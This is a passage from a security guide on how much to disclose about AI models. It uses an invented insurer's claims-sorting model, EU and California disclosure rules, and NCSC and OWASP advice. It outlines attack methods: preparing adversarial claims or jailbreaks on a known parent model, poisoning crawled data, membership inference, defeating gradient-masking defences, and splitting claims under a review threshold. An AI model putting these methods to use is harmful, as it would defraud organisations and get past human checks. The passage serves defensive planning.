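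A competitor could probably learn a model's architecture by planning a product that uses the model, although the law lets developers protect trade secrets when they share such information. Information reserved for the authorities is harder to get. Under the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, part of a voluntary code of practice, developers give business customers their information without waiting to be asked, but release the authorities' items only when the AI Office requests them and states a legal basis and a purpose.

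Providers that publish a model's parameters, architecture and instructions under a free licence don't have to write the first two kinds of documentation, unless the model is powerful enough to pose "systemic risks". They must still publish the training summary, which makes sense because the files anyone can download show the architecture but don't list the training data.

Article 78 of the Act requires authorities to keep the information they receive confidential. They may request only what they strictly need, and must store it securely and delete it afterwards. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes this as a flow of sensitive information to narrower audiences. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) compares it with European competition cases, where courts can limit sensitive documents to a small group of named readers. But an office that collects the designs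 of many companies' models is an attractive target for spies, and deleting a document after it has leaked doesn't undo the disclosure.

The insurer has none of these duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model normally becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Fine-tuning on a few years of insurance claims would take far less. The Act has separate documentation rules for high-risk systems, but its list of those systems doesn't include ones that sort motor claims, though it does include ones that price life and health insurance.

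By contrast, Cursor says that further training Kimi K2.5 to make Composer 2 took about three times as much computing as training Kimi K2.5 itself. If Composer 2 counts as a general-purpose model, Cursor therefore had to name Kimi K2.5 in a public summary when it launched Composer 2 in the EU, and an outsider shouldn't have needed a proxy to identify the parent model.

Complying with the Act also doesn't show that a company has protected its secrets. OWASP warns that the Act covers harm to people and society but not the risk to company secrets, so a firm that uses it as a security checklist will overlook that risk.

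### What the public summary contains

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires more detail about some data sources than about others.

| Source of data | What the provider must publish |
|---|---|
| Free public datasets | The name of each large one, with a link, and a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video |
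| Other private datasets | The names of the main ones if they are already public knowledge, otherwise a general description |
| Websites the provider crawled | The crawlers' names and behaviour, the dates, the kinds of site, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content |
| Users' data | Which services it came from and what kind of data it is |
| Data generated by AI | The names of the models that generated it, if they are on the market |

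A public dataset counts as "large" if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of its kind that the provider used. Smaller companies may list only the top 5% of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A provider that modified another company's model names that model and describes only the data it added.

The Commission left out some details to protect trade secrets. Providers don't have to publish the proportions in which they mixed their sources, and they give the total size only as one of three ranges. For text, the middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, a 10,000-fold difference, so readers learn very little about the size. But outsiders can sometimes estimate the proportions from a published tokenizer.

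Of these items, the list of domains would probably be the most useful to someone trying to poison training data. An attacker who knew which sites a developer crawls wouldn't have to post comments on random web pages, although the biggest sites are probably better at removing spam.

The Commission recommends that providers answer individual questions from rights holders about sites that aren't on the list. A newspaper can then learn whether a developer used its articles, and the developer doesn't have to publish every address. The provider would have to check who is asking, because the current owner of an old domain may have bought it recently to poison a dataset.

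### What companies have disclosed so far

The duty to publish a summary has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and older models have until 2 August 2027. The AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Omnibus, a set of amendments that came into force in July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems but not the rules on summaries. High-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 if part of a regulated product, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

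Companies were slow to publish summaries of their training content. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched in January 2026 and found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They found four from smaller developers and a similar document from Microsoft, and graded all five against 242 questions. The summary for Apertus, a Swiss public-interest model, got an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness, while Microsoft's document for Phi-4 got a D and an F.

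More summaries appeared as enforcement approached. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that the average transparency grade was about a C and that no provider had named the websites it crawled. The list in the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* has since grown to 80 summaries, with 46 models still missing one. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra has a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that in late August the AI Office sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries or joined informal talks.

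A company can get a good grade by filling in the form well without revealing much. Bria, an image company that trains only on licensed data, scored highly partly because the form requires little information about such data. Grades also depend on how much weight the researchers chose to give each question.

Some of the missing details would help rights holders more than attackers. Most providers name Common Crawl without giving the version they used. A publisher needs the version to check whether its articles were in the data. The version would be of little use to a poisoner, who can't change an old version and can already guess that developers will use the next one. It would be more useful for membership inference, because an attacker could use it to find matching data for shadow models.

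A developer can publish a model's parameters without being open about its data. DeepSeek-V4 is free to download, but its data summary got a D+ on both scores.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about their data, models and products. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40, partly because of changes to the test. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) notes that the team set stricter criteria for several questions and scored some companies for the first time. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power and how people used their models after release.

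California's training-data law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) to post a "high-level summary" of their training data online. The summary must include the sources or owners of the datasets, the approximate number of data points, and whether the data includes copyrighted or personal material. The law can apply to a company that fine-tunes someone else's model, but it exempts systems whose only purpose is security. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that the first filings from OpenAI and Anthropic contained broad descriptions and no details of particular datasets.

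### Bills of materials for AI

A software bill of materials is a list of a product's components. If someone finds a fault in a code library, companies can search their lists to see which products use that library. The two common file formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, added fields for AI models and datasets in 2023 and 2024 respectively. The G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies have been working on what an AI version should contain.

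The insurer's list would include the exact version of the parent model, a checksum for its file, the public collection of accident claims and the code libraries. If researchers found a backdoor in the parent model, the insurer could quickly check whether it had used the affected version. Without the list, the insurer would have to rely on an engineer remembering what the team downloaded two years earlier.

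A bill of materials, which lists a product's components, can be public or private whatever its format. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, whose main duties start in December 2027, requires makers of digital products to draw one up. Regulators can request it, but makers don't have to publish it. A company and its customers can use a private list to trace a fault, while publishing such lists would also let a fraudster find every product built on a parent model he knows how to attack.

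A company can also publish a short notice, known as a VEX statement, about whether a particular fault affects its product. This reveals much less than the full list, but what it reveals can still be significant. For example, a company that announces that its product is affected by a backdoor in a named parent model also reveals which model the product was built from.

### What defenders gain from openness

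Outside researchers find faults that developers miss, but they have to know where to look. Carlini and colleagues found the expired domains in image datasets from the same public lists a poisoner would use, and most of the datasets' maintainers then added checksums.

Openness also allowed David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory to search LAION-5B, a public list of about five billion images, for child sexual abuse material. In December 2023 he reported that it linked to more than 1,000 confirmed images of abuse. The maintainers withdrew the dataset and released a cleaned version the following year. Because developers of several image generators had named LAION-5B as a source of training data, people could tell which models might have learned from those images. A company's private dataset may have the same problem, but outsiders would have no way to know.

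Researchers who study attacks also need models with known training data, because they cannot measure how well membership inference works without knowing which texts the model was trained on. They can train their own small models, as Hayes and colleagues did, but the results may not apply to a commercial model many times larger.

People outside security also want this information. The Commission's notice mentions authors who want to enforce their copyright, people whose personal data a developer may have used, and firms that need to know whether a model was trained on enough text in their customers' languages. A developer's assurance that its training data is fine is of little use to any of them.

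These benefits require different kinds of disclosure. Thiel needed the list of images, but someone asking about their personal data needs an answer only about themselves. Companies that use a faulty parent model can trace it without the public learning its name. Independent research is the strongest reason to publish, because nobody can say in advance which outsider will notice the fault.

### Why developers hold back

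When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its technical report left out the model's architecture, size, hardware, computing power, dataset and training method. OpenAI cited competition and the safety implications of such large models. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time, but that he expected safety to matter more later.

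Companies still describe details of their datasets as commercially sensitive. In December 2025 xAI sued California over AB 2013, arguing in part that the law would force it to give away trade secrets. According to Blankvoort and colleagues, Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv in January 2026 that they were working to understand the EU's requirements. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* raised the suspicion that companies were using the year before enforcement to disclose as little as possible.

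A company may withhold information for competitive reasons but cite security, or the reverse. A third possible reason is legal protection. The AI Accountability Lab noticed that no summary mentioned any of the data sources involved in current lawsuits over AI training. Keeping those sources secret would protect a company in court even if it didn't prevent any attacks.

Developers nevertheless have a good security argument for holding some facts back. A developer can publish a fact later but can't withdraw it once other people have copied it. Some facts, such as the exact minute a crawler will copy a page, also help attackers a lot and almost nobody else. The argument is weaker for a model's general design, which the companies accused of copying Claude apparently didn't need to know.

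### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published a set of rules for military ciphers. The most famous is that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Another is that the key should be easy to change.

Modern ciphers meet this standard. The design of AES, which protects much of the world's internet traffic, is public. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. An attacker who tried a billion billion keys every second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. If a key leaks, its owner can choose a new one in less than a second without changing the design.

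Kerckhoffs's rule is that a system should be built so that publishing how it works does no harm. Most AI models don't meet this standard, because they have nothing that works like a key. People often cite the rule to argue that companies should publish how their AI systems work, but it doesn't show that publication is harmless for these models.

A model's parameters are the closest equivalent to a cipher's key, since they are private and everything else about the model depends on them. One difference is that a key with 127 of its 128 bits right still produces nonsense, whereas parameters similar to a model's own can be almost as useful to an attacker as the exact ones. Most of the jailbreaks that Tan and colleagues prepared on a parent model with their own method also worked on models fine-tuned from it.

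Parameters are also hard to replace. If the insurer's parameter file leaked, its engineers would have to retrain the model, and training the same parent model on the same claims would probably reproduce many of its weaknesses. Finally, cryptographers design ciphers so that an attacker can't work out the key from the output, but every answer a model gives reveals something about its parameters, and an attacker can sometimes calculate a whole layer from the answers.

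Some protections around a model do meet Kerckhoffs's standard. Differential privacy is one, since only the random numbers used in training have to stay secret. A checksum exposes an altered file even if everyone knows how to calculate it. If the insurer's ordinary software sends every claim above £3,000 to a person, a fraudster who reads that code still can't get a £5,000 claim paid automatically.

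PGP-Guard, Tan and colleagues' defence, uses a random key to secretly rearrange the parent model. The defender can publish the method but must keep both the key and the finished model private, and some attacks still succeed.

### Defences that failed once testers understood them

Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) how easily a weak defence can look strong. They examined nine defences for image classifiers that a leading conference had just accepted. The designers of each defence claimed it worked against an attacker with full knowledge.

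Seven of the nine defences worked by making the gradient useless, so an attacker couldn't tell which way to change a picture. Suppose a defence rounds the brightness of each pixel to the nearest tenth before the picture reaches the classifier. Pixels of 0.62 and 0.63 both become 0.6. Such a small change doesn't affect the classifier's answer, so the gradient is zero and an ordinary attack can't proceed.

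An attacker who knows about the rounding can get past it. Let g be the rounding step and f the classifier, so that the full system calculates f(g(x)). Because rounding changes a picture only slightly, g(x) ≈ x. The attacker runs the picture through the real system, but when he calculates the gradient, he treats g as if it did nothing:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f(y), where y = g(x).

This gives the attacker a usable direction, and he repeats the calculation until the pixel values have changed enough to round differently. For defences that change the picture at random, the researchers averaged the gradient over many random changes. They completely defeated six of the seven defences and partly defeated the other. In 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about newer defences for language models.

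The designers hadn't kept anything secret, but their defences had the same flaw as defences that rely on secrecy. They made the classifier's mistakes harder to find without correcting them. If the designers had kept their methods secret, outsiders would have had more trouble discovering this, and users would have trusted the original figures for longer.

Secrecy can still be useful as a delay if the defender uses the time. Carlini and colleagues warned OpenAI and Google before publishing their attack on a model's last layer, so the companies had time to change their services. Withholding the largest version of GPT-2 gave OpenAI about six months. That is enough time to study how people might misuse a model, but withholding it couldn't prevent misuse permanently.

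The insurer can apply the same test to the name of its parent model. If its engineers expect a fraudster to succeed as soon as he learns the name, hiding it only postpones the fraud. But if a spending limit and a human check would still stop most false claims, hiding it adds some delay on top of those defences.

### One fact for several readers

Developers can usually publish some details and share others only with selected outsiders. OpenAI's GPT-4 report said the company planned to give further technical details to outside parties who could advise it on how much to publish. Under the EU's rules, the public gets the size of a training set as a range that may span four orders of magnitude, while the AI Office can ask for the number of data points.

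The insurer could divide up its own information in the same way:

| Fact | Customers and the public | A firm that buys the software | An independent auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent model | "An open-weight language model" | The exact version, under a confidentiality agreement | The exact version and a checksum |
| Training data | "Past motor claims, including our own" | The public collection's name and the years the closed files cover | Samples of the closed files, viewed on the insurer's premises |
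| Test results | Overall accuracy, and how to appeal | Accuracy for each kind of claim | The individual claims that the model got wrong |

Unlike the original blog post, the public version tells customers that their claims may have been in the training data. It also reveals less that would help a fraudster. The auditor needs the most detail, because an average can hide a group of customers whose claims the model keeps sending to the fraud team by mistake.

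## How organisations protect this information

An organisation can decide who may see which facts about its AI system only if someone knows which records exist, and two years into a project, often nobody does. At the insurer, for example, the engineer who trained the first three versions has left, a consultant still has a copy of the spreadsheet of wrongly sorted claims, and the discarded trial models are on a shared drive under unclear names such as "final_v2_new".

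### Making a list

The list should cover system specifications, related datasets and related models, including failed experiments. In 2022 the NCSC advised organisations to record how they collected each dataset, how sensitive it is, who maintains it, how long they will keep it and how they will destroy it. A model's entry should also name its training data and include a checksum of the model file. Datasets and models need separate entries, because one dataset may have gone into several models. If the insurer has to delete a customer's claim, its engineers can look up which models were trained on it.

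In the later edition, the NCSC adds that every artefact should have an owner, ideally someone who helped to make it. Discarded trial models are the most likely to lack an owner, because nobody expects to use them again. The insurer could set up its training software to create an entry whenever it saves a model, which is more reliable than asking engineers to remember to add one.

A list doesn't stop any attack by itself, and it creates a new risk. An intruder who found a complete list of the insurer's models and their locations would save days of searching. Access to the list should therefore be restricted at least as tightly as access to the most sensitive item on it.

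Each entry also needs a sensitivity level. OWASP's DISCRETE control is to minimise access to technical details that could help attackers. Organisations should classify these details like any other sensitive data and cover them in staff training and risk analysis, but OWASP leaves the choice of levels to them. To set them, the insurer could ask what an outsider could do with an item, whether they could work it out anyway, and how long the engineers would need to change it if it leaked.

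Someone who sets a level for each item separately misses what several items reveal together, as when the job advert and the error message together revealed the parent model. Whoever sets the levels therefore also needs a record of what the insurer has already published.

### Restricting access

Most of the NCSC's advice on access is ordinary computer security. The NCSC recommends that organisations encrypt files, use multi-factor authentication, log who reads or changes each file, and give people only the access they need. It also suggests they consider requiring two people for the most sensitive actions. These measures mainly make it harder to steal the model or secretly change its training data.

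These protections are harder to apply to AI than to other software, because AI engineers usually work with real data. A developer can test a payment page with made-up customers, but a model trained only on made-up claims would probably be bad at sorting real ones. The insurer's development environment therefore contains the six years of closed claim files, along with the earlier models and the spreadsheet of errors.

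In 2022, the NCSC warned that an intruder in an insecure research environment could learn a model's architecture and use it to build a surrogate. The later edition drops this example and warns that a project started in an insecure environment may have vulnerabilities that are hard to remove afterwards. The architecture hardly matters for the insurer, since anyone can download it with the parent model. The original warning is more relevant to companies that design their own models.

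Companies also have to protect ideas, which is harder than protecting files. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so copying it takes time and is likely to show up in a log. A training trick that took a team a year to discover may fit in one sentence, and an engineer who changes jobs will remember it. A company can tell each team only what that team needs to know, but then fewer colleagues can notice a mistake.

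Strict access rules can also backfire. An engineer who has to wait three days for permission to open a dataset may keep a private copy next time, and the organisation won't have a record of that copy.

### Reviewing what goes out

Both NCSC editions recommend a release review, a check before publication of what an attacker could learn from a document or artefact. The review should cover marketing material, privacy policies, research papers and open-source code. Privacy policies describe the data a company collects, which can be a good guide to a model's input features.

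Reviewers compare the information with known attacks and the system's weaknesses, then weigh the risk against the benefit of publishing. The NCSC wants people from several backgrounds to take part in the review. It also wants organisations to brief non-technical staff, since someone in marketing could easily name the parent model without knowing it matters. Reviewers should also consider how the organisation may use the model later, because a prototype that an engineer describes at a conference could become a product in two years.

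The two editions differ on one question. In 2022 the NCSC told reviewers to ask whether the intended message could reduce the harm to security, which probably means whether the organisation could make the same point while revealing less. In the later edition, the question is whether the message is worth the risk. The earlier question seems more useful. If the insurer's engineers wrote their blog post to attract job applicants, they could probably have attracted just as many by writing "we fine-tuned an open-weight language model on past claims".

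The later edition refers reviewers to two cases in MITRE's ATLAS catalogue, the copying of Proofpoint's email filter and the rebuilding of GPT-2. Of these, a review of documents could have caught only the GPT-2 problem, where OpenAI had published a paper. Reading press releases would not have revealed Proofpoint's scores in email headers, the identifier in Cursor's network traffic or the detailed log in Cylance's antivirus software. A release review should therefore include the product. Before each new version is released, someone should search its traffic, error messages, logs and installed files for model names and scores.

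Reviewers can put rough numbers on a decision. Suppose attackers make n attempts a year and each success costs the organisation L. They succeed with probability p₁ if they know the fact under review and p₀ if they don't, and q is the chance that they will learn it even if the organisation doesn't publish it. Without publication, their average success rate is qp₁ + (1 − q)p₀. With publication it is p₁, so publishing adds an expected yearly loss of

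n × L × (1 − q) × (p₁ − p₀).

In an invented example, the insurer receives 1,000 false claims a year, and each one it pays costs £1,200. Fraudsters succeed 9% of the time if they know the parent model and 5% if they don't, and there is a 70% chance they will find out which model it is even if the insurer doesn't publish its name. Publishing the name would then cost 1,000 × £1,200 × 0.3 × 0.04 = £14,400 a year. If the chance of finding out is only 20%, the cost rises to £38,400.

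The result depends heavily on q, which is usually a guess. The formula also assumes that publication doesn't change the number of attempts, although an easier attack may attract more attackers. The formula is a poor guide to rare disasters, such as the exposure of thousands of customers' claims, because an average can make them look acceptable.

Neither NCSC edition gives evidence that release reviews reduce attacks. Such evidence would be hard to collect, because an organisation rarely knows what an attacker has read and can't count the attacks that a review prevented. The insurer could more easily test how much outsiders can learn. It could give a hired tester two days to identify the parent model and datasets from public sources, then repeat this with a different tester after a year of reviews. This would measure how well the insurer keeps its secrets, but not whether keeping them prevents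 fraud.

### Showing users less

The NCSC recommends giving different users different amounts of detail. An engineer who services the system may need the model's exact confidence, while a customer may need only the outcome. A user who needs some of the detail could get rounded numbers, or a chart on a screen instead of access through a program. The later edition adds that the most secure setting should ideally be the only option, and that it should be the default if there are others.

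The number of possible answers gives a rough idea of how much information rounding removes. If a service divides 100% among three classes in N equal steps, it can give (N + 1)(N + 2)/2 different answers. The base-2 logarithm of this number is the most information, in bits, that one answer can carry.

| What the user sees | Possible answers | Most information per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities to a hundredth of a percent (N = 10,000) | 50,015,001 | 25.6 bits |
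| Probabilities to a whole percent (N = 100) | 5,151 | 12.3 bits |
| Only the winning class | 3 | 1.6 bits |

Hiding the probabilities cuts the information released by a factor of 16, but not every risk falls by that much. It prevents an attacker from calculating a model's final layer exactly and weakens membership inference, though it barely affected the copies of classifiers that Krishna and colleagues made. An organisation worried mainly about copying will gain little from hiding the probabilities.

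Showing less detail also makes mistakes harder to spot. A claims handler would like to know whether the model gave a claim a 51% or a 99% probability of fraud, and a customer whose claim has gone to the fraud team would like a reason. The insurer can show its handlers the probabilities but send customers letters prewritten by staff, so that outsiders can't fingerprint the model.

OWASP acknowledges that DISCRETE conflicts with another of its controls, AI TRANSPARENCY, under which organisations should tell users roughly how a model works, how it was trained and on what kind of data, where the data came from, how accurate the model is and what risks remain. OWASP advises organisations to be transparent while minimising information that helps attackers, but this advice only restates the conflict.

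The stated purpose of AI TRANSPARENCY offers a more helpful test, which is whether users learn enough to decide how far to rely on the system, what data to give it and what precautions to take. Customers might act differently if they learned that the insurer trains its model on past customers' claims, or that the model often misjudges motorcycle claims. Few would if they learned the exact version of the parent model. The test doesn't cover independent researchers, who may need the details that customers don't.

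DISCRETE also suggests that choosing a model unfamiliar to attackers has an advantage. The advantage may be small, since many of the jailbreaks that Tan and colleagues prepared on one parent model also worked on models made from another. Fewer people have also looked for faults in an unfamiliar model, so the insurer could be replacing a well-known weakness with one that nobody has found yet.

### Deleting data and old models

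The simplest way for an organisation to protect data is not to keep it. OWASP recommends running experiments to identify the fields and records that don't improve a model, and removing them. The insurer could train one model on six years of closed files and another on the latest three. If the two perform equally well, it can leave the older files out of training and no longer has to worry about someone using the model to test whether an old claim was in the training data. If the engineers replace customers' names with codes, they have to protect the table that links the codes to the names.

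Old models need the same attention. An earlier version of the deployed model is usually a better surrogate than the parent, because it has already learned to sort claims. In the earlier notation, last year's version has parameters w₀ + Δ′, where Δ′ is probably close to the deployed model's Δ. An old model can also reveal whose records its developers used, so the NCSC advises organisations to treat it as a representation of its training data and dispose of it as carefully as the data. Disposal is hardest for copies on devices the organisation does not control.

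Deleting everything would leave the insurer with no earlier version to return to if someone poisoned the training data. The insurer may also have to explain a decision that a customer disputes three years later. The NCSC suggests working out in advance whether such explanations would need logs, parameters or training data. For many disputed claims, a log of the claim and the model's answer may be enough. The insurer could then keep two known good versions in offline storage and delete the rest, including copies in backups and on engineers' laptops.

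### How much the guidance agrees

Several other bodies give similar advice. MITRE's ATLAS catalogue lists measures to limit the technical information an organisation publishes and the release of artefacts such as model files. The UK government published a code of practice for AI security in January 2025. The European standards organisation ETSI followed with a technical specification that has 13 main principles and covers a system from design to end of life, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI*. One principle is to identify, track and protect assets, according to UKAuthority's *ETSI publishes principles for cyber security of AI*. ETSI later published a full European standard on the subject, EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025).

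In October 2026 ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, published ISO/IEC 27090, which gives guidance on detecting and mitigating security threats to AI systems, such as data poisoning, membership inference and model theft (ISO/IEC, 2026). IsecT, a consultancy, says in its summary, *ISO/IEC 27090* (2026), that the standard covers each threat in about a page and has an annex showing which assets each attack affects. An organisation could compare this annex with its own list of assets. IsecT mainly criticises the standard for concentrating on deliberate attacks and largely disregarding accidents and insiders. This is a serious gap for anyone protecting documents, which often leak because an employee was careless.

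Another European standard, prEN 18282, was still a draft in October 2026, and OWASP expected publication in early 2027. It is mainly for suppliers of high-risk AI systems, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2026) by DIN, the German standards body. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* lists data poisoning, inputs that mislead a model and attacks on confidentiality among the standard's subjects. Following the standard would help a supplier show that it complies with the EU's AI Act only after the EU lists the standard in its Official Journal. The insurer's system isn't in the high-risk category, so the standard isn't aimed at it.

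The agreement between these documents is weaker evidence than it looks, because they share many authors and sources. ETSI's standard builds on the UK code and on guidelines from the NCSC and its US counterpart, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. OWASP says it contributed substantial parts of both ISO/IEC 27090 and prEN 18282. The advice may still be right, but the five documents that recommend an inventory are not independent evidence that inventories work.

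### The insurer's decisions

The insurer has already published the names of its parent model and public dataset. It could delete the blog post, but other websites may have copies, and its readers already know the names. The table therefore applies to next year's model, which the engineers plan to build from a different parent.

| Item | Who needs it | What it would help an attacker do | Could he infer it? | Decision |
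|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent model's name | Engineers, auditors, firms that buy the software | Prepare false claims on a similar model, or use a backdoor in the parent | Hard from three outcomes, easy from a careless job advert | Leave it out of publicity if the licence allows, but plan as if fraudsters know it |
| List of datasets | Engineers, auditors | Poison the public collection, build a surrogate, choose data for membership inference | He can guess the public collection but can't see the closed files | Publish the kinds of data and keep names and download dates internal |
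| Preprocessing | Engineers | Hide details in the part of a long claim that the software cuts | Partly, by filing claims of different lengths | Restrict it, and send every shortened claim to a handler |
| System prompt | Engineers | Learn rules and limits | He can find some limits by trial and error | Put nothing secret in it and move limits into ordinary software |
| Claims the model got wrong in testing | A few engineers, the fraud team, auditors | Copy wording that the model has already accepted | Only by filing many claims | Allow named people only, and log every use |
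| Earlier versions of the model | Two engineers | Build a very close surrogate, or test whose claims are in the closed files | No | Keep two offline and delete the rest |

Restricting access to the list of wrongly sorted claims probably gives the most protection for the effort. Few people need the list, a fraudster would struggle to recreate it, and the insurer can protect it in an afternoon. The engineers shouldn't delete it, because they need to test later versions of the system on the same claims.

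Whether to hide the parent's name is more debatable. It takes little effort if the engineers only have to leave one line out of a blog post, and Tan and colleagues' results suggest that this could halve the success of a weaker attack. It would be much more disruptive if the insurer also had to censor conference talks, refuse to answer customers' questions and tell its own staff less. The insurer could reasonably take the easy precautions and skip the others.

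For preprocessing and the system prompt, changing the system does more good than keeping its details secret. If an insurer's software cuts the middle out of long claims, a fraudster could put inconsistent details there, and he might discover by accident that this works. The insurer has much less to hide if it sends every shortened claim to a person.

### Making the information less useful

Before launch, the engineers should attack their own model with false claims prepared on its parent. They need enough claims to get a meaningful result. Suppose they prepare 200 on a surrogate made from the real parent and 200 on a surrogate made from another popular model. The deployed model approves 34 of the claims prepared with the real parent (17%) and 20 of the others (10%). The standard error of the difference is

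√(0.17 × 0.83/200 + 0.10 × 0.90/200) ≈ 0.034.

The difference of 7 percentage points therefore has a 95% range of about 0.3 to 13.7 points, so knowing the parent model might help a fraudster a great deal or hardly at all. With 1,000 claims of each kind and the same percentages, the range would shrink to about 4 to 10 points. The engineers can run such a test without filing any claims, so a larger test would mostly need more computing time. They should repeat it whenever they retrain the model, since the NCSC recommends treating a retrained model as a new one.

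The same test can show whether a defence works. One candidate is PGP-Guard, Tan and colleagues' method of rearranging the parent model before fine-tuning, although nobody has shown that it protects a model that sorts claims.

The NCSC's 2022 advice also suggests using several models with different architectures. The insurer could require two models built from different parent models to agree before it pays a claim automatically. If a false claim had a 9% chance of fooling each model and the two made independent mistakes, it would fool both 0.81% of the time. But different models often make the same mistakes. If 60% of the false claims that fool one also fool the other, 5.4% of false claims would get through. Requiring both to agree would also delay more honest customers. If each model sends 10% of honest small claims to a handler, the two together could send up to 20%.

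To guard against poisoning, the engineers can compare each new version of the public collection with the copy they used last year and examine the changes. The NCSC recommends methods for finding poisoned records only as a last resort, because researchers have tested them mainly in academic settings. Regular accuracy tests may reveal general damage, particularly if the test data is stored away from the training data, so an intruder is less likely to reach both. OWASP warns that these tests usually miss backdoors. The insurer could also check whether its new model approves many more claims from any particular garage than the old one did.

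Limiting queries makes it harder to copy a model or refine an attack by trial and error, but it does not hinder attacks that need only one query, such as membership inference. Differential privacy would limit membership inference but make the model somewhat less accurate. The NCSC also advises organisations to decide in advance what normal use looks like, so they can investigate unusual patterns. For the insurer, an unusual pattern might be several new customers describing different accidents in nearly the same words.

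OWASP's control on model privileges limits what a model can do once an attacker has misled it. For AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, OWASP recommends cumulative limits, because a series of permitted actions can add up to a forbidden one. Similarly, if the insurer sends every claim above £3,000 to a person, a fraudster can file three claims for £2,900 each to avoid this review. The insurer's ordinary software should also limit the total that it pays automatically to any one policy, bank account or garage over several months.

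In the invented example with 1,000 false claims, fraud costs 1,000 × £1,200 × 0.09 = £108,000 a year if everyone knows the parent model. A limit that stopped half of the successful claims would save £54,000, while hiding the parent model's name would save £14,400. The limit would also work against fraudsters who don't need the name. But honest customers who make several claims in a bad winter would have to wait for a person to review them.

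Human reviewers who approve hundreds of correct decisions in a row tend to stop looking closely, which OWASP calls approval fatigue. OWASP suggests saving human review for actions with serious effects. For some of these, such as payments, the AI system can prepare the action and a person can release it. That person should see the actual payment details rather than the model's summary, and the model must not be able to change the payment after approval.

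### After a leak

The insurer could need months to replace a parent model whose name has leaked, whereas a user can replace a leaked password in a minute. The NCSC's advice on incidents covers reporting, investigation and sharing lessons, but not what to do about the parent model.

Returning to an earlier version of a model, the usual response to poisoning, doesn't help if that version came from the same parent model. Denying a leak is risky because an outsider may be able to prove it happened. Engineers should start with whatever they can change fastest.

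On the first day, the insurer can lower its limit for automatic payments from £3,000 to, say, £1,000 and send a larger random sample of claims to its handlers. It should also save its logs before the system overwrites them. Over the following week, the engineers can use the parent model to prepare new false claims, see which ones the deployed model approves, and search recently paid claims for similar wording. They can then label the approved test claims as false, add them to the training data, and retrain the model from the same parent. This should reduce the known weaknesses, but a fraudster may find others.

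Changing the parent comes last, and it may help less than the insurer hopes, because a strong attack can still work when the attacker prepares it on the wrong parent. The insurer could shorten the wait by keeping a second model built from a different parent ready. It would have to retrain and test this spare as often as the main model, which is expensive for a model it may never need. An insurer that already requires two models to agree could instead replace one at a time.

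Other leaks need different responses:

- **The list of datasets.** The engineers should change the date of their next download and examine every record added since the leak.
- **Claims the model got wrong.** The insurer should immediately send anything that resembles those claims to a handler, and keep doing so until a retrained model gets them right.
- **An earlier version of the model.** The insurer should assume that someone can prepare attacks on it in private. It should also ask its lawyers whether this counts as a breach of personal data, because European and UK law may require a report to the regulator within 72 hours.

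An outsider may discover a leak before the insurer does. The NCSC recommends giving outsiders a clear way to report vulnerabilities and allowing researchers to publish what they find. It also encourages organisations to share what they learn from incidents, with sensitive details removed. The insurer could warn other insurers that fraudsters are preparing claims on a particular open-weight model, so that they can test their own systems against it. The warning would also confirm the model's name to any fraudster who was still guessing, so the insurer should tighten its payment limits first and initially share the warning privately.
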